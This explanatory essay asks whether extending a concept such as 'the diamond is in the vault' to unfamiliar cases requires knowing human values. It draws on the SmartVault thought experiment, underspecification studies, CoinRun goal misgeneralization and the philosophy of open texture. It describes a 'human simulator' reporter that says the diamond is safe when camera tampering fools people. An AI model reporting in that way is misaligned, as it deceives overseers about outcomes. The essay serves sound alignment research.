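# Does extending a learned concept safely to new cases require information about human values?

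## What does it mean to extend a concept safely, and what is in dispute?

Concept extrapolation means applying a concept learned in one range of cases to cases outside that range. A concept here is any rule, stated or learned, that separates the cases it applies to from those it doesn't, such as "diamond", "dead" or "in the vault". People extrapolate concepts all the time, mostly without noticing, and a machine-learning system does it whenever it processes an input unlike its training data. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about what a system needs in order to do this safely. Some hold that it needs value information even for a plainly factual concept, meaning information about what people want, care about or think right, as opposed to how things are.

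### The diamond in the vault

The dispute grew out of a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. In it, a building called the SmartVault protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. An AI runs the building because no human knows how to work all the actuators together. The AI's core is a predictor, a trained model that takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge which forecasts look good, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI searches for a sequence of actions whose forecast the second model rates highly.

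A plan can score well because it keeps the diamond safe, or because it swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. These outcomes look identical on screen. But Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor that correctly forecasts the output of a rigged camera must reflect the rigging somewhere in its computation. So they propose adding a reporter, a second component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "is the diamond in the vault?"

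The reporter is trained on labelled data, which are cases paired with the right answers. For example, a person watches a clip of an untouched pedestal and marks it "yes". People can label only what they understand, so the training cases have to be easy ones, in which a weak AI controls the actuators and any tampering is obvious. After training, the reporter has to answer questions about plans that no human can follow. Moving from training cases to cases drawn from a different population is called distribution shift.

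Most of the report concerns one way this could go wrong. The designers want the reporter to learn to translate the predictor's computation into human terms, and they call a reporter that does this the direct translator. But the reporter might instead learn to give whatever answer a person would give after watching the footage, which would make it a human simulator. The two give the same answers on the easy cases. They differ only when tampering would fool a person watching the footage, and then the human simulator reports that the diamond is still there when it is gone.

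The right answer is clear in that failure because Christiano and colleagues deliberately consider only questions whose answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what had happened. Their problem covers a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the real one. They leave out more borderline cases, such as a thief who replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years.

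Christiano and colleagues have a larger reason for the restriction. If the reporter answers factual questions truthfully, people can use their own values to judge a plan, and nobody has to get those values into the machine first. They list the complexity and incoherence of human values first among the problems their report does not engage with. They think that an AI that keeps people safe and gives them room to grow wiser lets them leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. They think border cases can wait too, because something has already gone wrong once it is unclear whether people are alive or healthy, so a good plan should not depend on how those cases are decided. They describe this as a hope with a good chance of working out, and they say that their research programme would make sense without it.

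### When a concept comes apart

A system can fail outside its training range in two ways, and only one of them is at issue here. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer, describes a classifier trained to tell pictures of wolves on snow from pictures of foxes on grass. The classifier may learn only to tell white from green, in which case it will misclassify a wolf on grass. Every human observer would still recognize the wolf, so the concept is clear and the classifier has failed to learn it.

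The primer's other example is death. Doctors once defined death as the stopping of the heart, which was easy to check and went together with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and have the patient out of bed the next day. A police AI using the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for multiple killings. People themselves had to revise their concept of death, and most adopted brain death instead. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the primer who also argues that alignment has to involve human values, calls this model splintering. It happens when the features that defined a concept stop fitting together as the world, or someone's model of it, changes.

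The proposed remedy is concept extrapolation, which Franklin and colleagues describe as extending the concept to the new environment while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. Someone still has to decide which part of the meaning to preserve. Brain death kept the permanence of the older concept of death but gave up its ease of measurement. A society could have chosen the reverse, and it is not obvious that it would have been mistaken about biology. A collection of Alignment Forum posts, also titled *Concept Extrapolation*, gives the much stranger example of defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields, where the original concept might hardly make sense.

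The report by Christiano and colleagues deals mainly with ontology identification, the task of matching the predictor's way of describing the world to the human way. In their survey of related work, they call model splintering "in some sense" the other half of ontology identification, and they set it aside.

What "safely" requires depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the vault, a false "no" wastes a good plan, while a false "yes" loses the diamond. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to the Alignment Research Center's report, therefore requires that a safe reporter never answer "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may err in the other direction. Because a reporter that always answered "no" would pass, it also requires a correct "yes" in at least one case beyond the easy ones. This standard is sensible for the case of a thief with a fake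 diamond, but it is harder to apply to a splintered concept because it presupposes a true answer, and the dispute is partly about where that answer would come from.

### Miles's claim

*Robert Miles's Shortform* (2022) challenges the hope of learning human concepts without learning human values. Miles considers a training dataset that contains only objective questions, like "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", and none like "Should we go ahead with this plan?" He claims that such a dataset cannot determine how our ontology (the concepts we use to describe the world) extends to situations far from those in the data. People revise their concepts when they meet something sufficiently novel, he argues, and "the process by which these updates happen depends on human values", which the dataset leaves out by design. A system could therefore learn every concept that people have today perfectly and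 still be unable to work out how they would extend those concepts to a new situation.

Miles proposed this in a few paragraphs, crediting conversations with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Adam Shimi, and did not claim to have proved it. *Implications of automated ontology identification* develops the idea, arguing that adjusting concepts is "fundamentally about our values" even when the concepts themselves are not. It adds a semi-formal argument about what would follow if a safe reporter could repeatedly extend its own training set, but acknowledges that this is not an impossibility proof.

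The claim breaks down into two premises and a conclusion:

1. In a case far from the training data, the right answer depends on what people value.
2. Labels on factual questions do not contain this information about what people value.
3. So a system that reliably answers such cases rightly got the information from somewhere else.

The word "reliably" is needed, since a system might always guess well.

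The argument depends mostly on the premise about right answers, which can be restated using a term from *Value-laden*, an entry first published on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. A concept is value-laden when one cannot reliably determine whether it applies without knowing a good deal about human goals and desires. "Important side effect" is an example. If a cancer cure slightly raises the level of a thyroid hormone, probably nobody minds. If it slightly raises serotonin and the patient's emotional state changes markedly, people do mind, and a chemical analysis alone will not reveal which change matters to them. Miles is in effect claiming that "the diamond is in the vault" also becomes value-laden once the cases get strange enough, although nobody would have called it that when the diamond is on its pedestal.

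The argument has a gap here. Miles's reason is about how people revise their concepts, but the premise is about which answer is right. The reason supports the premise only if the right answer is the one people would settle on after revising their concepts. That assumption is plausible for "dead" but less so for "diamond", if one thinks that the word refers to a certain crystal structure and that people who decided otherwise would be using the word for something else.

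It also matters how broadly one defines "value". *Reward splintering for AI design*, a post on how a goal should survive when its concepts splinter, says that people extend definitions by drawing on things such as consistency, respect for the individual, conservatism, simplicity, and analogy with other values. The post calls these meta-preferences, roughly preferences about how one's preferences should develop. Respect for the individual is clearly a value, but simplicity and consistency are also standards that any learner might apply to any data, even with no interest in human beings. If they count as values, the premise becomes easy to defend and not very interesting.

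The premise about labels can also be questioned because people chose to ask about diamonds and not about dust, and a careful learner might infer something about their concerns from that choice. But Miles needs only that the labels carry too little information about values to determine how the concept applies to the distant cases.

The conclusion is compatible with a system that extends concepts well. Of any such system, *Implications of automated ontology identification* asks, "where did that information come from?" Possible sources include text written by people, answers people give while the system is in use, and the learning method's built-in preference for some rules over others.

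### How strong is "requires"?

A plan might grind the diamond to dust and leave all of the dust in the vault. Is the diamond still in the vault? The claim that answering this requires information about values could mean any of three things, which differ greatly in strength.

On the constitutive reading, human values are part of what makes the answer right. Even all the physical facts about the dust do not settle the question without facts about what people want from diamonds.

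The necessity reading is about finding the answer. There might be an objective answer about the dust that no system could reliably reach without knowing what people care about. Similarly, the key to a coded message doesn't determine what the sender wrote, but nobody may be able to recover the message without it.

The usefulness reading is a much weaker claim. An apprentice who knows what the jeweller cares about will learn more quickly which stones to reject, but one who has no idea why anybody wants a diamond may also learn this after seeing more stones.

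The usefulness reading is compatible with the plan of learning concepts first and leaving values to the people who ask, but the constitutive and necessity readings call that plan into question. If a system extends concepts better after learning about human values, that supports the usefulness reading but does not by itself support anything stronger. One system that reliably extended a concept to distant cases without any value information would refute the necessity reading for that concept. Miles's statement that the extrapolation is "not possible" from objective questions alone is a necessity claim, and so is Arbital's definition of "value-laden", because it concerns what an agent could not reliably determine.

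### Meaning, caring and acting

Two confusions can make the claim look either trivially true or much more alarming than it is.

One distinction is between what a questioner meant and what people value. Any system that answers a question has to know what the question was. If "information about values" covered everything about the questioner's intentions, then classifying anything at all would require it, and Miles's claim would be trivially true. But someone can have one kind of information without the other. An insurer might stipulate that "diamond" means a single crystal of carbon above a certain weight. Someone with no idea why anyone insures diamonds could then tell that the dust is not a diamond. Conversely, someone could know that the owner cares only about resale value and still not know whether her question was about the stone or about her wealth. People rarely stipulate so much in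 advance, so a listener fills in what they meant by guessing what they wanted. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how often a listener can recover the meaning without such guesses.

The other confusion is between having information about values and acting on it. A burglar who knows which heirloom a family treasures most has accurate information about their values and puts it to bad use. A reporter might contain a detailed model of what the vault's owner cares about, use it only to interpret her questions, and have no influence on which plan the AI carries out. So even if Miles is right on the necessity reading, it does not follow that a system must share or pursue human values to answer questions about diamonds, or that a system with the information is safe. The owner could still decide whether to go ahead with a plan, as Christiano and colleagues wanted. But they would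 lose the shortcut, because somebody would have to get a fair amount of information about human values into the reporter before she should trust its answers about strange cases.

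## What do labelled examples leave open about new cases?

Miles assumes that correct labels on easy cases leave the answers to strange cases open. An example with only two features shows how this happens.

### Four rules that fit the same labels

Suppose each case in the vault has two features. S is 1 if the camera shows the diamond and 0 if it doesn't. R is 1 if the diamond is in the room and 0 if it isn't. A person has labelled two of the four possible cases, written (S, R). They marked (1,1) "yes" and (0,0) "no", so S and R agree in every training case. Nobody has labelled (1,0), where a thief has taken the diamond and taped a photograph of it over the lens, or (0,1), where the diamond is still in the room but a coat hangs over the camera.

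A rule gives a yes or a no for each of the four cases, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. The labels fix two of the four answers and leave two free, so four rules survive:

| Rule | (1,1) | (0,0) | (1,0): photograph over the lens | (0,1): coat over the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | yes | no | yes | no |
| R | yes | no | no | yes |
| S and R | yes | no | no | no |
| S or R | yes | no | yes | yes |

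Machine-learning researchers use the term "version space" for the set of all rules under consideration that fit every label seen so far. Here it contains four rules, which split two against two on each of the new cases. More data of the same kind would not help, since all four rules would still fit after a million more clips of an untouched pedestal. S is the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues worry about, and R is the direct translator that they want.

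A learner that gives an answer for (1,0) must have started with fewer than sixteen rules, or with a preference among them. Suppose its designer allows only S and "S or R". Both rules fit the labels and give "yes" for (1,0), so the version space is unanimous and the learner answers "yes". If another designer allows only R and "S and R", the same two labels lead to a unanimous "no". The answers differ only because the designers made different assumptions. If the right rule is R, the first designer excluded it before training began, and no training case will reveal the mistake, because both remaining rules get every label right.

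With ten yes/no features, there are 1,024 possible cases. If people label 1,000 of them, the other 24 can be labelled in 2²⁴ ways, so about 16.8 million rules fit those labels. For any particular unlabelled case, half of these rules give "yes".

A case like (1,0) may not be rare, since neither of its values is new. The training cases include S = 1 and R = 0, just never together. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, give a medical example. The patients in a training set might be aged 25 to 60, but the Hispanic patients among them only 30 to 40, so a Hispanic patient of 50 would be a new combination of familiar features. They count a case as extrapolation if it lies outside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region that contains every weighted average of the training cases. (In the vault example, the hull is the straight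 line from (0,0) to (1,1), and both unlabelled corners lie off it.) In several standard datasets used in social applications of AI, a considerable share of the test cases fell outside the hull. Yousefzadeh and Cao add that such a case need not be strange, so their count is evidence that extrapolation is common, but not that it usually goes wrong.

### Grue and free lunches

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made much the same point about science in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined a thing as "grue" if it was examined before a certain date and is green, or if it was not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. So "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence up to then equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined later.

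Goodman argued that whether "grue" seems like an artificial word with a date hidden in it depends on the words one starts with. A person who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green". His solution was that people project "green" onto new cases because they have long done so, which he called entrenchment. On this view, labelled examples leave out how people have used a word in the past. A system without that information could extend the word wrongly, but the information is not about what anybody wants from emeralds.

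The no-free-lunch theorems generalise the even split in the vault. They show that all learners are right equally often on cases they have not seen, when results are averaged over every possible rule with equal weight. In the vault, guessing "yes" for (1,0) is right under two of the four surviving rules, and so is guessing "no". David Wolpert, who proved the early versions, applies this to scientific method in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). He argues that scientists' practice of checking hypotheses against held-back data must itself correspond to a bias towards some kinds of answer.

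Most objections to the no-free-lunch theorems concern the equal weight they give to all possible problems. Goldblum and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, that neural networks are biased towards such structure, and that the theorems may therefore not restrict machine learning in practice. Lattimore and Hutter argue in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) that a single general bias towards simple rules is enough to do well on every problem that has structure to find. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) that the theorems are about algorithms whose only input is data. Many standard algorithms also take in a model, a set of assumptions chosen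 for the application, and one can justify the algorithm relative to that model. A learner still needs a bias under all of these arguments, and the remaining disagreement is about whether a good one is easy to get.

In the vault example, a bias towards simplicity counts against "S and R" and "S or R", which take longer to state. But it does not help us choose between S and R, which mention one feature each, and the diamond's safety depends on that choice.

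### When labellers answer different questions

Labels can also be ambiguous because the people who gave them understood the question differently. When two people are asked to mark pictures of birds, one may accept a drawing of a bird while the other accepts only photographs of real birds, even though neither is mistaken about what the picture shows.

In *Is a picture of a bird a bird*, Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo (2023) measured how much this matters. Ten participants in an open challenge searched a public collection of about nine million images for pictures that a machine had probably labelled wrongly. They submitted 10,668 distinct image-label pairs, using 23 labels that included "bird", "lipstick", "athlete" and "funeral". In the first task, 41 raters in the United States, India and Canada chose between answers such as "Bird", "Not Bird" and "Unable to tell", with 19 ratings per pair. In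 the second, 56 other raters in the United States and India judged whether a machine's answer was right, with 14 ratings per pair. They rated the 8,326 pairs on which a model had disagreed with the first raters or the first raters had disagreed among themselves.

Parrish and colleagues called a pair clear if at least 66% of the raters agreed on "yes" or on "no". Across both tasks, 40.3% of the pairs were a clear yes, 21.2% were a clear no and 38.5% were ambiguous. Even for "bird", a seemingly plain concept, slightly more than half were ambiguous. Of the pairs rated in both tasks, 35.8% changed category between them. For one image labelled "bird", 12 of the 19 raters in the first task could not tell and 6 said yes. In the second task, where the machine had answered that it was not a bird, 13 of 14 raters said it was.

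These figures need some discounting. The participants had picked the images for their difficulty. The two tasks used different people as well as different wording, and with 14 ratings, a pair near the 66% line can cross it by chance. Only 15 pairs switched between a clear yes and a clear no, and the other pairs that changed moved into or out of the ambiguous category. Some of the doubt was also about the scene and not the concept, because nobody can tell from a photograph whether a person in a white coat is a physician. Still, a modest change in the set-up changed many labels, and people can also answer differently when they judge whether something breaks a rule than when they describe it.

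The raters' disagreement was at least visible in this study, but in the vault it would be hidden. Suppose one labeller takes the question to be "does the screen show the diamond?" and another takes it to be "is the diamond in the room?" Both questions have the same answer on (1,1) and (0,0), which is partly why those cases are easy. The labellers therefore give identical labels, and checking their agreement would not reveal that they are answering different questions.

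### Equal scores, different behaviour

The best-known evidence that this matters for large systems trained on rich data, and not just for a toy example with two features, comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data.

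D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects others at rate β and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early case counts determine only that difference. A rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with 2 infectious days. But infections peak at about 30% of the population with the first pair of values and at less than 5% with the second. They found fits to identical early data whose forecast peaks differed by orders of magnitude. To narrow the possibilities, epidemiologists use other evidence, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus.

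Fifty copies of an image-recognition network, a ResNet-50, were trained in runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the network's starting values. On ordinary test images, all fifty scored close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary images did not detectably predict its score on the pixelated ones. The networks failed to different degrees, which suggests that the training data were compatible with several rules and that the seed determined which one each network learned. If the data had simply favoured one bad rule, all fifty should have failed in the same way. Ten models for detecting eye disease also varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from their training data than on photographs from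 familiar types.

Those networks are old, but the effect also appears in recent ones. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-recognition model built on a language model to 460 hours of recorded English six times, each with a different seed. On new recordings of the same kind, the six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection of speech, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version that scored best on the familiar kind of speech scored worst. A model four times the size showed the same pattern over three seeds, with differences of up to 0.06 points on familiar speech and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

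When Ginjala and colleagues increased the training data from 100 to 460 hours of the same kind of clean speech, models trained with different seeds differed more in how unequally they performed for speakers of different ethnicities. Increasing it to 960 hours, including harder recordings, reduced the differences on most measures but did not remove them. This fits the toy example, where more copies of (1,1) add no information and a single (1,0) adds a great deal. However, the study could not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, and it covered only one family of models in one language. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one model outperforms another.

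Retraining a model and looking for disagreement can therefore show that the data left something open. It does not always work, because all the runs may share an assumption. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) describes a related problem in language models that write code from incomplete task descriptions. Each model wrote ten programs for each incomplete task in MBPP, a set of short programming problems. All ten were indistinguishable in behaviour on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model. The descriptions allowed several readings, but the models kept choosing one, often the wrong one. Like the learner that allows only S and "S or R", they agreed for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

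### Running to the right

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and pits, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and rewarded them only for reaching it. When the coin was then placed at random, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, just as S and R had the same labels. A later replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), reports that a standard agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that moved and jumped rightward at random.

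"Go right" is also the simpler rule. Langosco and colleagues expect that in many environments a stand-in for the intended goal will be easier to learn than the goal itself. A bias towards simplicity would then select the wrong rule.

Each agent had two parts, one that chose actions and one that estimated how promising the current situation was. When the experimenters made the end wall permeable, the part that chose actions moved the agent through it in all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall. The estimating part gave its highest rating to the position just before the wall. The two parts had generalized differently from the same training data, and neither had learned to value the coin.

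In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. We can call this a mistake only if we know that the designer cared about shape and not colour, which we couldn't learn from any fact about gems or lines.

A little variety in training helps a lot. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when they put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough.

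More recent work shows that a few cases that distinguish between goals are not always enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents in three small grid worlds, two of which had a mouse looking for cheese. They varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and its stand-in required different behaviour. With standard training, agents still learned the stand-in until that share reached about 10% in two of the worlds and 1% in the third. This happens because rare levels have little effect on the average reward. If the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of levels distinguish the goals, an agent that ignores the cheese in all of those levels loses at most 0.01 on average. A training process that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may never correct it. In the vault example, a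 single label on (1,0) eliminates two rules only if the learner must fit every label.

Their remedy is to keep training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. They prove that an idealised version of this avoids the problem. In the experiments it usually did better than standard training, although in one of the worlds a version that had to estimate the shortfall did worse. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the levels that separate the two goals. It can find the revealing cases, but somebody must already have settled the right answer to them. (A system could also ask a person which of the fitting rules they had in mind.)

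### Watching what somebody does

In CoinRun the designers wrote the reward. Designers often prefer to have the system infer the reward from people's behaviour, but Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even unlimited data can leave the reward undetermined.

Suppose a guard can press a button or do nothing, and doing nothing is worth 4 to him. The button locks the door half the time and sets off an alarm the other half. If he values a locked door at 10 and an alarm at 0, pressing is worth 5 on average, so he presses. If he values the alarm at 10 and the locked door at 0, pressing is still worth 5, and he behaves the same way. A system could watch him forever without learning which outcome he values. Now suppose a new button locks the door nine times out of ten and sets off the alarm the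 rest of the time. Pressing it is worth 9 to him if he values the locked door, so he presses, but only 1 if he values the alarm, so he doesn't.

Skalse and colleagues show that this can be arbitrarily bad. If an action's possible results have different probabilities in the new environment, then for any value you choose, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that value in the new environment. For example, the better button is worth 100 if the locked door is worth 123.75 and the alarm is worth −113.75, and the average under the old button is still 5.

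The theorem applies only when rewards depend on how an action turns out. If they depend only on the situation and the action taken, this particular ambiguity disappears. The theorem also concerns data such as demonstrations of behaviour, and other kinds of data can reveal more about the reward. If the guard compares a locked door directly with an alarm, his preference is obvious. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between short sequences of events, with a particular pattern of random error, determine the reward for everything that can happen in the training environment. These comparisons don't determine the reward for events that cannot happen there, which for a vault would include any kind of theft nobody had thought of.

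The watching system lacks information about values because it was trying to learn a reward function, which describes what somebody wants. In the epidemic example, the missing information was how long patients stay infectious. In the vault example, one labelled clip of a robbery would eliminate S, and one of a covered camera would then leave only R. The same number of rules would remain if S and R were arbitrary marks on a card that nobody cared about. So labels on easy cases do lack information that a learner needs for new ones, but when the concept is factual, showing that this information is about values takes a further argument.

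## Why might even a factual concept need values to extend it?

In *Implications of automated ontology identification* (2022), Alex Flint, Adam Shimi and Robert Miles give an informal argument that the missing information is about values even when the concept is factual. They start from the reason people have concepts.

The world contains far more detail than a mind can hold, so people compress it. A concept such as "diamond" keeps a few distinctions and discards the rest. Good concepts mostly follow real divisions in the world, because those divisions help people predict what will happen. This is why Flint and colleagues expect a good predictor to contain something that matches human concepts.

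But the world has many real divisions, and a person can keep track of only a few. When a new case doesn't fit the ones people have been tracking, they can usually revise their concepts in several ways that are equally simple and fit the facts equally well. Flint and colleagues claim that people choose among these revisions according to their goals. A system that extends "diamond" to a deeply unfamiliar case therefore has to judge whether an extension is good enough for people's purposes, which requires knowing those purposes.

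### The visiting pilot

One of the three had recently been at a paragliding event where people distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots. They did so for legal and practical reasons, but whether a given pilot had a licence was a matter of fact. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country, without a local licence. Classifying the visitor was not difficult, but there was more than one reasonable way to do it, and the people there chose one that suited their goals.

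If the organisers kept their list of licensed pilots mainly to satisfy an insurer, they would leave the visitor off it. If they used it to decide who could launch without supervision, they might add the visitor. An assistant who had watched them sort fifty local pilots would have seen the same labels either way, because the locals who had the licence were also the ones who had the skill. The choice between S and R in the vault is similar, but the vault's owner had R in mind all along, whereas the organisers may not have had either licence or skill in mind as the rule until the visitor turned up.

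The example has a weakness. Everybody knew the visitor had no local licence, so one could say that "licensed" applied as clearly as ever, and that the organisers only changed their minds about whether it was the distinction they needed. In that case the example shows that goals guide which concepts people choose, which few would deny, but not how an existing concept applies. The difference may not matter much to an organiser who asks "is this pilot licensed?" to find out who can fly safely alone, since a truthful "no" would mislead her. But it matters to the argument, which needs cases where the concept itself doesn't settle whether it applies.

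It also requires the sound revisions to give different answers in the case at hand. Researchers who believe in natural abstractions, which are summaries of the world that many different learners would arrive at, expect such differences less often. Philosophers have been collecting better examples since the 1940s.

### Cats, gold and mothers

Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) explains that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagines checking that there is a cat next door by looking at it, stroking it and getting it to purr. Later the creature grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Nothing that anyone has said or done with the word "cat" determines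 whether this creature is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. "Cat" has open texture, which means people can't close the gaps in its definition this way because they don't know in advance where the gaps are. Waismann thought most empirical concepts have open texture.

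"Mother" is a more realistic example, which Shapiro and Roberts take from a dictionary entry by the philosopher Simon Blackburn. The word is not vague in ordinary use, but technology now allows one woman to produce the egg, another to carry the foetus and a third to raise the child. Blackburn thinks it is fruitless to ask which of them is the real mother. People had assumed that, adoption and stepmothers aside, one woman did all three. When that assumption fails, they can decide who counts as the mother, let the word have several meanings, or coin terms such as "gestational mother".

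This example supports Flint and colleagues better than the pilot does. Each of the three extensions follows a real division in the world, but each identifies a different woman as the mother. A doctor tracing an inherited disease wants the woman who produced the egg, a midwife wants the one who is pregnant, and a school that needs a permission slip wants the one raising the child. Even with every biological and social fact about the three women, a system could not determine which one to name without information about why someone was asking.

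Waismann's other example, gold, is more contentious. He imagines a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation, and says that people might then have to modify their definition. Many philosophers would disagree, following Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke. On their view, "gold" is a natural-kind term, which refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the familiar samples. Scientists can find out whether the strange metal shares that nature, and if it does, it was gold all along. Ben-Yami (2025) complains that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. That distinction matters here because people may hesitate over the metal only because they don't know enough physics, in which case learning more would settle the question. Their goals could help settle it only if they would still hesitate once they knew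 all the physics.

"Diamond" looks like a natural-kind term too. If it is, extending it might require chemistry but no information about values. Shapiro and Roberts neither endorse nor reject the theory, but they question how widely it applies. It is unclear what makes a word a natural-kind term, or whose intentions decide this. People also classify things for many purposes besides science: a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. Putnam himself granted that which properties are important depends on one's interests, though he gave priority to the structural properties that scientists care about.

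The plan grinds the diamond to dust, which the theory still clearly classifies as diamond because each grain has the same crystal structure. But the owner asked about *the* diamond, a particular stone, and chemistry doesn't determine whether a stone survives being ground up. So her question has open texture even though it contains a natural-kind term.

### No vehicles in the park

The best-known debate about extending a plain descriptive word comes from law. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart thought that every general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard cases and lack others. In the penumbra, neither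 the facts nor logic can settle whether something like a toy car is a vehicle for the purpose of the rule, so somebody has to decide. He held that a rational decision there depends on some view of what the law ought to be.

Hart also described a judge who applies a ban on vehicles in a park without considering its purpose. The judge notices that a standard vehicle runs on land, can carry a person and propels itself, and uses these features to define the word in every case. He must then ban an electric toy car and allow bicycles, whatever the consequences for people in the park. A classifier trained only on pictures of cars and park benches could easily learn the same definition.

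In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) replied that even the core depends on purpose. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck seems to be a standard vehicle, yet it is far from obvious that the rule excludes it. Fuller also considers a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who fell asleep sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, and a man who had settled down with a blanket and pillow but hadn't yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger was asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the other man and let the passenger go would be unfaithful to the law, and he clearly thinks not.

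Fuller argues that some cases seem easy because people can see roughly what the rule is for and would reach the same verdict however they spelled out that purpose. The park rule keeps out a noisy car whether it exists to preserve quiet or to protect walkers. Fuller doesn't discuss labelled data, but his explanation implies that we can't tell from labels on easy cases which purpose is the right one. The purpose matters for a fast, silent electric scooter, which wouldn't disturb the quiet but could endanger walkers.

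Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, points out that Hart was mainly arguing against legal realists, who he thought exaggerated how indeterminate the law is because they concentrated on difficult appeals. Fuller mostly accepted Hart's account of the penumbra, and used his truck example to challenge the idea that language alone fixes the core. A reviewer on Jotwell, a legal scholarship review site, thinks most legal theorists side with Hart, but Schauer's essay persuaded the reviewer that Fuller was right. The claim made by Miles and his co-authors doesn't depend on Fuller being right, because it concerns cases far from the standard ones, where both Hart and Fuller thought a sensible judge considers what the rule should achieve.

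A legal rule is an awkward model for a factual question, though. Somebody made the rule for a purpose, so one can agree that the truck is a vehicle and still say that the rule shouldn't apply to it. The owner's question about her diamond is somewhere between the two. It has the form of a factual question, but she asks it to decide whether to let a plan go ahead.

### Learning what counts as rude

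The philosopher John McDowell made a stronger claim about evaluative concepts in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). He argued that an outsider could not follow how a community extends such a concept without trying to understand what its members see in the things they group together. The outsider has to grasp their point of view but doesn't have to share it. Suppose a visitor to a village memorises a list of things its people call rude: staying seated when an old woman comes in, asking what a present cost, and refusing a second helping (though not a third). Then a guest looks at his phone while his host is pouring the tea, and the villagers agree at once that this is rude. The visitor could not have predicted this, because the items on the list have nothing in common except the kind of offence they give.

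McDowell's opponents were non-cognitivists, who hold that value judgements express attitudes and do not report facts. *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, by Croom, sets out the position that McDowell attacked. It concerns "thick" concepts, such as "rude" and "brave", which both describe and evaluate. They claimed that these concepts can be separated into a descriptive part and an evaluative part. The cases that fit the descriptive part have, on their view, something in common apart from the evaluation, so a person can learn to recognise them without sharing it. If that is true, the visitor only needs a better description of what the villagers react to.

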